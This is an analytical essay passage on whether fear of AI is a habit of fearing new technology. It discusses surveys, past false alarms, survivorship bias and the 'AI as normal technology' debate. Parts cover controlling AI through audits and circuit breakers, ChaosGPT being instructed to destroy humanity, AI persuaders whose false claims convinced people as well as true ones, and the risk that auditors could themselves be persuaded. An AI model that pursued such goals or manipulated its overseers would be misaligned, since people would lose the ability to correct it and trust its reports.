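If people fear AI because it is unfamiliar, those who use it should fear it less. Annenberg's summer survey is a good test because it covers several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, by how often they had used it in the past month:

| Effect on | Never | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
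|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Frequent users are much less gloomy about the country and about education, but just as gloomy about jobs and privacy. This may be because using AI shows people its benefits, since unfamiliarity alone would not produce that pattern. Brauner and colleagues mention a common finding that people who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe, and an AI tutor or assistant is useful for learning but not for privacy.

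The relationship could also run the other way, with people avoiding AI because they dislike it. The Next Web reports that 60 percent of Americans who don't use chatbots cite a lack of interest. In Annenberg's spring survey, 46 percent of people who never used AI and 47 percent of those who used it a little were negative about its effect on the country, and only frequent users differed noticeably. Annenberg interviewed nearly all of the same people twice, so it could check whether those who took up AI between interviews became less worried. That would be much better evidence than comparing users with non-users.

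Age differences make it less convincing that using AI simply reduces fear of it. In the summer survey, 37 percent of people under 30 used AI many times a month or more, compared with 21 percent of those 65 and over. But 47 percent of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 percent of the older one. Use may still reduce fear within each age group, but young people must have other reasons for concern that outweigh this effect, and a worse job market is an obvious candidate. Russians show the opposite age pattern, with 68 percent of those over 60 considering fears of losing control of AI justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30.

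Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as more of them have used it. *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent in two years, while Pew's measure of concern went from 51 to 52 percent. These figures don't settle whether using AI reduces concern. In Annenberg's data, non-users were about 19 points more likely than users to expect AI to have a bad effect on the country. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, a 16-point rise in use would lower the national figure by only about 3 points, which other news could easily offset.

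Knowing about AI and using it may affect people's views of it differently. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In the paper's own survey of 960 Americans, most people were aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how companies collect data and decide to release a model. Someone can therefore use AI every day and know only some of its risks.

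## The record of past warnings about technology

Polls about AI cover one technology over a few years, so they can't show whether people would have feared any new technology. Earlier technologies are a better test. People have long raised alarms about new inventions, and many of those alarms look foolish now. This is the best historical support for the view that people fear AI out of a habit of fearing new technology, but its strength depends on how often such alarms were right, which is hard to count.

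### A cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. Few parents worry about radio drama today. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses Preston's study to introduce a four-stage pattern that she thinks repeats with each popular new technology.

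A panic begins when a technology spreads quickly and people connect it with a social change they already dislike. Americans, for example, owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. The people who raise the alarm usually fear for groups with less power, above all children, rather than for themselves. Ancient Greek philosophers worried that writing might do harm, and 18th-century critics thought novels were addictive and made readers reckless and immoral. Orben adds that many people believe technology changes society but society can do little to steer it. In one study she cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

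Politicians then take up the cause and leave scientists to find the answer. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about legal restrictions on comics, but teenagers continued to be aggressive. Orben suspects that comics made a convenient target because the other possible causes of delinquency were much harder to address.

In the third stage, researchers start from scratch with each new technology. They have asked almost the same questions about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Each time, they first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later distinguish between types of use and groups of children. Without a shared theory, they can't apply what they learned about radio to television. One researcher was already complaining in 1951 that the field went through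 the same stages with every new medium.

Finally, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and the public turns its attention to a newer technology. Concern about the old one fades, although nobody has shown that it was harmless.

This last stage is good evidence that novelty attracts fear, because Orben finds that fear of a technology usually falls when something newer appears rather than when research results come in. But the same finding makes it harder to conclude that the old fears were wrong, since people mostly stopped asking before anyone had settled the question. Orben thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful technology, and she wants faster research so that people can recognise it.

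Her examples are also nearly all media, and the feared harm is to children's minds and behaviour, not extinction. She chose technologies that had caused a panic, so her review can't show how many others people adopted without one.

### Catastrophes that never came

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts fear of AI at the end of a long line of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s some writers thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis also cites peak oil and the fear that machines will abolish work, which goes back to the Luddites of the early 19th century.

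Lewis's "all" conflicts with his own essay, in which he treats nuclear war as a real existential danger, the only one technology has created, and suggests that it taught people to imagine the others. He also counts as wrong a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. Governments reported roughly that many deaths, but estimates based on excess mortality are at least twice as high. Even on Lewis's figure, the 2019 warning was closer to the truth than an expectation of no pandemic.

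Several of his examples aren't fears of technology. People who predicted famine underestimated technology, since higher-yielding wheat and rice did a lot to prove them wrong. Their mistake is evidence that forecasters can be too gloomy about the world, but it is poor evidence that they overrate what a new invention will do.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

To learn how often alarms are false, someone has to define a false alarm, collect cases and check each one, rather than rely on anecdotes. Hansen and Tickner did this for government regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which authorities took measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

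They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, most of them from a few writers. They then checked the evidence on each case, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then turning to national agencies, and to journal articles where no such review existed. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

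| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Alar, the apple chemical that Kuran and Sunstein used to illustrate an availability cascade, is among the trade-offs.

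The most expensive of the four false positives began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after vaccinating about 40 million people, because they were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, several times as often as unvaccinated people.

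Acting on a false positive can still have been sensible. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so a $135 million programme that fully prevented a repeat would have been worth the money if the chance of one was above about 3.5 percent, leaving side effects aside. The planning was worse than the decision to prepare. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

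In 1977 the United States began requiring a warning label on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does so by a mechanism that appears not to apply to humans. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and it approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found that irradiated food was safe to eat. After southern corn leaf blight destroyed much of the American maize crop, the Department of Agriculture planned in 1971 for extra planting to make up for another bad year. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.

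Fear of novelty explains these four cases poorly. In two of them, officials expected a past disaster to repeat. The blight had happened only a year earlier, which makes it a much better example of recency bias than any fear of an invention. People had been eating saccharin for decades before the government acted. Only food irradiation was arguably a new technology that frightened people, and even that dates from 1916, when it was tried on strawberries in Sweden.

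### What the count leaves out

The 88 cases are a list of accusations, not a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 does not measure how often regulators make mistakes. If the critics of regulation looked for the clearest examples they could find, the small number that held up weakens their case. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false positives, one in eight was a false positive.

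That fraction depends on contested judgements. An earlier version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, concluded that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against precaution. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study called many uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, it accepted a company's contamination of its own product as enough evidence of a real risk, and sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. If Cox were right about seven of the 28 risks classed as real, and governments had acted against all seven needlessly, the share of false positives would rise from one in eight to about one in three.

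The standard of proof also keeps the number low, because showing that something is harmless takes far more evidence than showing that it might be harmful. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Some of the 32 unresolved risks are presumably harmless too, so four is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

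For the recency-bias argument, however, the main problem is the eleven alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 a paper on 12 children suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be linked to autism. Large studies found no connection, and in 2004 most of the original authors withdrew their support for the finding. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Health agencies recommended it throughout, so the scare does not meet the study's definition of a false positive. But the recency-bias argument is about public fears like this one, whether or not governments act on them.

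We also can't simply add the eleven cases to the four. No government acted in any of the eleven, but that doesn't tell us whether there was any danger. One of them is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

Regulators also filter the public's fears before acting on them. American agencies have to follow slow procedures, weigh costs against benefits and defend their rules in court. Hansen and Tickner give this as one reason they found so few false positives. A country could therefore have hardly any baseless rules even if many of its public scares were baseless. To find out how often the public is wrong, someone would have to list alarms without knowing how they turned out, for example from one year's newspapers, and then check every one. Nobody seems to have done this on any scale.

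### Which warnings people remember

People who compile lists of silly fears about technology usually already know the outcome. This creates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some selection. Suppose people raised the alarm about 100 technologies and 40 of them did serious harm. A writer who wants to amuse readers will choose from the other 60, so every fear on the list will be baseless. The list would look the same whether 5 or 90 of the technologies had done harm.

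Lists of supposed overreactions sometimes include real dangers. The 88 cases came from such lists, and they included asbestos in schools, PCBs, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Writers who want to alarm readers can likewise select only warnings that came true, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, and their lists are no better as evidence of how often warnings come true.

Some warnings about technology that are now cited as foolish were partly right. The blogger algon33 reviews several in *the doomers were right*. People said machines would put textile workers out of work, and the machines did. People said coffee houses would upset the social order, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Socrates thought writing would weaken memory, and hardly anyone can now recite an epic poem.

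Other examples in the essay are much weaker. It counts the fear that Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to consort with devils as correct because people are now happy to have a devil as the hero of a story, which isn't what the parents feared. It also counts warnings about homosexuality and divorce, which predicted changes in behaviour whose supposed harm depends on the values of whoever gave the warning. It asserts without evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The author admits that the old pessimists got many details wrong and that most of these changes were worth having.

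Lewis and algon33 reach opposite conclusions about whether the textile workers' warning was right, though they rely on much the same facts. Weavers lost their livelihoods, while the economy gained more jobs than it lost. The answer depends on whether the warning was about those weavers or about employment in general. Scoring a warning as simply right or wrong hides partial success, as it does in tests of AI models. Someone who predicted that coffee houses would destroy society scores zero, even though they may have been right that coffee houses would help bring down a government.

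But past warnings that were partly right give little support to predictions of extinction. If those warnings were typically right about the kind of harm and wrong about its size, then a warning that AI will kill everyone is better evidence that AI will do some damage than that it will cause extinction.

### Harm that people averted

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade finding and correcting the dates, the United Nations set up a centre to coordinate the work, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent failures in their missile-warning systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and "Y2K" came to mean a panic over nothing.

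The ozone layer is a clearer case. Chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases down. A 1994 book still presented ozone loss as an overblown fear, so Hansen and Tickner included ozone loss in their collection, but they classed it as a real risk.

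Successful prevention makes past warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose 30 out of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and people prevent 20 of them, so only 10 disasters happen. Someone who counts disasters will conclude that 90 percent of the warnings were false alarms, when the correct figure is 70 percent. This mistake may also lead people to stop acting on warnings, and then more of the next 30 real dangers will do harm.

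However, anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the harm was prevented, so the claim needs checking. Scientists understood how certain gases destroyed ozone and measured the damage before those gases were phased out. Programmers could prove that the Y2K fault existed by setting a computer's clock forward and watching it fail, but this didn't prove that the fault would have brought down power grids. Estimating how much harm the repairs prevented would require comparing organisations that fixed their systems with similar ones that didn't.

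### Warnings that nobody could record as correct

Past predictions of human extinction have all failed, but no one could have observed a different record, because a correct prediction would have left no survivors. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, concludes that these failures therefore give little comfort, and that for all anyone knows "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

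Writing about natural disasters, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that would leave no observers happen, because no observer's past contains one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2005, in work that includes *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. Life on Earth has lasted about 4 billion years, but if intelligent beings take that long to evolve, any that exist will find that life on their planet has survived that long, even if cosmic accidents sterilise the average planet every thousand years.

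The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that people who have survived for a long time have evidence that their world is fairly safe, because long survival is much more likely in a safe world. He thinks it is a mistake to treat them like someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who will catch only big fish and learn nothing from that about how many small fish are in the pond. The size of the holes doesn't depend on the fish, whereas the existence of survivors depends on how dangerous the world is.

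Suppose two possibilities are equally likely at first. Either every major new technology has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, or none has any. People then develop 20 technologies and survive. The chance of surviving all 20 was 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, in the dangerous world and 100 percent in the safe one. The probability that the world is the dangerous one therefore falls from 50 to about 11 percent. This holds even though nobody could have observed humanity's extinction.

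The argument is subtler when some people live through a disaster. Suppose a supervolcano has an unknown chance of erupting in each century, and each eruption has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If the chance of an eruption is one half, survivors will, on average, find eruptions in only a third of past centuries, because many of the histories with more eruptions left nobody to study them. Survivors therefore seem to have a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of an eruption.

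But suppose they look back on 30 centuries and find exactly 10 eruptions. A one-third chance of an eruption per century makes that record about 5.5 times as likely as a one-half chance does. The odds of surviving ten eruptions were about one in a thousand, but they are the same in both cases and don't affect the comparison, so survivors can estimate the chance of an eruption from the frequency they see.

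Some doubt remains about special assumptions. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper (Rose 2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*), one participant worked through a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent. After one safe year, the probability of the higher risk falls to 36 percent. Another participant showed that the answer becomes 38.5 percent if there are two inhabited planets and one makes a particular assumption about which observer one might have been. They came to agree that even this small difference has another cause. So the survivor selection effect explains why the record contains no correct prediction of extinction, but it doesn't make the record worthless.

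The larger limit of this record as evidence about AI is that it concerns other dangers. Humanity's survival of railways, nuclear power and gene splicing is evidence that those technologies were unlikely to kill everyone, but it is evidence about AI only if AI belongs in the same group. Failed religious prophecies are even less relevant to AI.

Near misses can provide evidence about the risk of extinction, because survivors can record them. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, history should contain several accidents that killed a tenth or a third of all people, and it contains none. This is reassuring about dangers that come in all sizes, but less reassuring about a danger with a threshold effect.

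### How much a warning is worth

A warning about a technology is evidence of danger if people warn about harmful technologies more often than harmless ones. Suppose that 5 percent of new technologies do serious harm, and that people prominently warn about 90 percent of the harmful ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 would be harmful, and people would warn about 45 of those and 285 of the 950 harmless ones. So 45 of the 330 technologies with warnings would be harmful, or about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent of all technologies.

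In this example 285 warnings, or 86 percent, are false alarms. Yet the chance of serious harm is 14 percent when there is a warning and less than 1 percent when there is none, compared with 5 percent overall. A precaution that removed the danger would be worth taking after a warning if it cost less than about 14 percent of what the harm would cost.

The result depends heavily on how often people fear harmless things:

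| Share of harmless technologies that people warn about | Chance of serious harm, given a warning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% |

False alarms make a warning completely uninformative only in the last row, where people are equally quick to fear everything. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Orben's cycle gives some reason to think it is one of the lower rows, at least for media that children use, but she didn't count the technologies that caused no panic. We can't get that figure from the study of 88 cases either, because it started from alleged mistakes.

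The starting probability matters as much. Technologies fairly often cause serious harm, but none has caused human extinction. If someone thinks that one technology in a thousand could cause it, a warning of the same quality raises their estimate from 0.1 percent to only 0.3 percent. Raising it to 10 percent or more would take much stronger evidence than people being worried.

Such evidence can come from checking how the harm would happen. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* mentions a detailed technical report that physicists wrote when people feared that heavy-ion collisions at the Brookhaven laboratory might destroy the Earth. The physicists examined how this could happen and found no credible danger. Suppose that a check of this kind clears 95 percent of harmless technologies and mistakenly clears 10 percent of harmful ones. If public warnings put a technology's chance of serious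 harm at 14 percent, passing the check lowers that chance to under 2 percent, while failing it raises the chance to about 74 percent. Experts have not cleared AI in this way, and the forecasting surveys show that they don't agree that it is dangerous either.

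## Arguments over whether frontier AI is different in kind

Nobody has checked AI the way physicists checked the Brookhaven collisions, so most people judge it by comparing it with something they already know. Sceptics tend to choose electricity, while people who expect a catastrophe choose nuclear weapons, pandemics or the arrival of a more intelligent species. The comparison they choose also affects whether they expect risk to grow smoothly.

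### The case for continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for treating AI like earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, because much of the process depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Researchers can invent a method suddenly, but companies then have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work to benefit.

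For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI looks similar when measured by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

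Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic illustrates the danger of faster adoption. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already noticed.

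In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took two decades because they couldn't safely learn by trial and error. Ajeya Cotra, who debates him there, asks whether better AI might apply what it learns in areas where data is easy to collect to areas where it is hard to collect, which would remove much of this speed limit.

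Narayanan and Kapoor treat control of AI as ordinary engineering. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and point out that people decide how much power a system gets. A company can give an AI system access only to what its job requires, audit its work, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They also expect people to come to trust systems in stages. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

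Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, governments would require companies to report accidents and would help defenders adopt AI. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies, because a flaw in a model everybody depends on would expose everybody at once. They admit this is a gamble, because widely available models help society adapt if AI is a normal technology but could let loose something uncontrollable if it isn't.

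Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They argue that even self-improving AI would run into external limits. They therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, but they concede that self-improving AI might cause "some discontinuities in impact" and recommend early-warning systems for it.

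If news about capability can't count against the thesis, it has to be tested against how people use AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel thinks people are adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable". In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades.

The economist Amar Bhidé reaches a similar conclusion from the history of invention in Project Syndicate's *The New Emperor's Old Clothes*. Steam engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics and mRNA vaccines all developed gradually, as many people found and solved unexpected problems and laws and courts adapted. He treats the Manhattan Project as an exception, because a wartime government gave it overriding priority, and calls nuclear weapons a misleading analogy for AI. AI has progressed haltingly for more than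 seven decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 40 years after an IBM researcher wrote his first chess program, and its successor Watson won a television quiz but failed as a business.

Bhidé wrote this in 2024, and part of his evidence is out of date. He had found chatbots useless for his own book because checking their answers took longer than doing the work himself. His historical argument doesn't depend on that experience, but the exception he makes for the atomic bomb weakens it. If the bomb came quickly because a government treated it as urgent and spent enormous sums on it, AI may come quickly for the same reason. His claim that machine learning needs clear feedback from a stable process is more convincing, and it fits METR's results on tasks that need judgement.

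Slow adoption is most reassuring about harms from ordinary use, such as faulty medical software or sudden mass unemployment. It is much less reassuring about crime, since criminals don't need regulatory approval or a retrained workforce. It could even make crime worse if attackers get new tools before hospitals and power companies update their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI helps defenders find their own weaknesses first, and that the best protection against a fraudulent email is a good filter, whether or not AI wrote the email. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies have strong reasons to give AI power before there is good reason to trust it.

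### Autonomy

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work, not what AI is. A change can start slowly and be foreseen, yet still be unlike anything before it. It argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI imitates it and can act on its own. However, "different in kind" covers several properties, and each might make AI more dangerous at a given level of capability, make the danger rise faster as capability grows, or do neither.

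The closest precedent for AI autonomy is probably a pathogen. A virus spreads without help, but it evades immunity only through random mutation and selection. An AI agent can predict what a defender will do, prepare for it, and try something else if that fails. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and even a thermostat has a little. Planning against an opponent is closer to a difference in kind, because earlier machines did this only in narrow settings such as chess.

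Autonomy also makes the risk curve steeper. If a person has to handle a share h of the steps in an attack, that person can run about 1 ÷ h attacks at once. That is 10 attacks when h is 10 percent, 100 when it is 1 percent and 1,000 when it is 0.1 percent. Going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent automates less than one more step in a hundred, yet it multiplies the number of attacks by ten. The number can keep growing this way until the attacker runs out of computing power or targets.

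Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI has only the autonomy people grant it, and that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The May 2026 essay replies that companies in a race will tolerate mistakes, that armed forces already use AI, and that many people let it answer their messages unsupervised. In 2023 someone built a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It posted threats on Twitter and did no real damage. This is somewhat reassuring about the AI of 2023, but it also shows that at least one person will give a system such instructions, regardless of what sensible businesses do.

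### Copying

AI is easy to copy, but so is ordinary software, so this doesn't make AI different in kind from every earlier technology. It does set AI apart from nuclear weapons and from human experts, since a new surgeon takes many years to train.

Using copies of the same model in many places can make a catastrophe more likely even if the average amount of harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a serious software failure. If they use different software and the failures are independent, about 10 hospitals fail in a typical year and the others can take their patients. If they all use the same model, all 1,000 have a 1 percent chance of failing together each year. The expected number of failures is 10 a year in both cases, but 1,000 failures at once can overwhelm a country's health system.

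Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that every copy of a model shares the same flaws, and they cite the worms that infected Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They propose using many different models. Copying also makes repairs easier, because one correction can fix every copy, provided that someone finds the flaw before an attacker does. Copying makes risk grow less smoothly in another way, by spreading new abilities all at once. Everyone who can download a new model gets its new ability on the day the developer releases it, whereas tractors reached farms one at a time.

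### Speed

AI's speed is a difference of degree, because machines already act faster than people can follow. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators responded with rules that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks require great speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool and leave people in charge of the overall system.

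A difference of degree can still have a large effect when harm compounds. If people need ten hours to respond to a problem that doubles every day, the problem grows by about a third before they act. If it doubles every hour, it grows about a thousandfold. Speed therefore mainly raises the risk from AI that can already spread or multiply its damage, and matters much less for a system that produces a flawed legal brief.

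### Generality

Electricity can power almost anything, but somebody first has to invent the lamp, the motor or the refrigerator. Narayanan and Kapoor describe computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new. With a language model, a user can often just ask. This continues a long trend, but it could eventually remove the need to invent each application, a step that slowed the adoption of electricity.

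They don't think it has. The algorithms that recommend posts on social media have become much more general, but the products around them still need about a million lines of code. The May 2026 essay answers that AI now writes much of that code. This weakens the argument even if the code is still needed, because writing it was supposed to take time. The parts of adoption that AI can't do for people, such as changing laws and habits, would then account for more of the delay.

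General AI raises risk partly because it adds to dangers in many fields at once. A better engine made vehicles more dangerous but didn't help poisoners, while a better general model may help with hacking, fraud and biology. Overall risk grows more smoothly when different technologies improve at different times, and general AI weakens that effect. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that society already defends itself field by field. They consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and would fight it by controlling dangerous materials and equipment. That works only as long as those controls stop people who have much better advice than before.

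### Helping to build its successor

Iron tools helped people make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI calls this weak recursion and considers it normal in the history of technology. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its own successor without people, which has never happened. METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. Ball thinks this is good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and he suspects that people did most of the specifying.

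Ball's distinction is useful, but it concerns who is in charge rather than how fast AI improves. A loop with people in it could pass the threshold for a chain reaction, and each gain could be smaller than the last even if AI designed its successors alone. Ball grants that weak recursion may bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen, and greater risk with it. He opposes banning it, which is unsurprising from someone who works at an AI company, but he writes in a personal capacity and wants outside evaluators inside the largest laboratories.

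The strength of the feedback therefore matters more than what it is called. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that he could be wrong. In the chain-reaction model, his estimate means that k is 0.1 to 0.2, so an initial gain would eventually grow by only 11 to 25 percent. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues puts k at about 0.6. In any case, feedback is the property most likely to make risk rise faster, because it affects how quickly all the others improve.

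### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about AI's capabilities. They argued that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limits are so severe that machines far outperform people. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance in forecasting and persuasion. So they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

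The May 2026 essay calls both predictions baseless and says events are already proving them false. It cites new mathematical proofs and protein structure prediction, where human methods stalled at about 40 percent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The proofs that followed in the autumn greatly strengthen this general point. But the essay's evidence on forecasting doesn't show that the prediction had failed. It reports that AI had overtaken the median member of the public but was still about 20 percent behind superforecasters, the trained people whom the prediction was about, and was on course to match them in mid-2027.

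In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a similar criticism from Alexander, who argued that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as possible. They said they had never meant a fixed biological limit. Forecasters get better with data, training and software, including AI, so progress in AI improves human forecasting too. But if the human team can consult the AI it is competing against, the AI can hardly ever beat it by much. A better test is whether people add anything to the AI's answer. According to the May essay, human partners still improved the play of chess programs for some years after Deep Blue, but became useless around 2013.

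On persuasion there is much better evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about something neutral:

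| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 |

The researchers gave the debaters, who included four world champions, several advantages. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

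The AI beat the debaters mostly by writing more. It replied at once with about 294 words, while they took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell who was making things up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work consistent with this, in which factual richness mattered more than tailoring the message to the person. Another study, however, found that tailoring helped considerably.

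In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity raised about 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this kind of test in advance. They discussed an earlier experiment in which people could give away a £20 bonus, and said it proved little because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to £1. The May 2026 essay mentions real self-harm, including suicides after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are much more serious, but they don't show that AI was more persuasive than a trained person would have been. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, therefore hasn't clearly failed.

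The reasoning behind it has done worse. If skilled people were close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have beaten world-champion debaters by more than half. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that AI lost its advantage at human speed, since they always accepted that machines are faster. But this means persuasion is more like chess than they thought, and people who use AI to win an argument won't slow it down to human speed. The result also affects their case for control, because the people who audit an AI system can be persuaded too. Narayanan and Kapoor said control would be much easier if superhuman persuasion turned out to be an unfounded concern.

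This is alarming only up to a point. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, which most voters and bank clerks would not do.

### Catastrophe without a leap in AI

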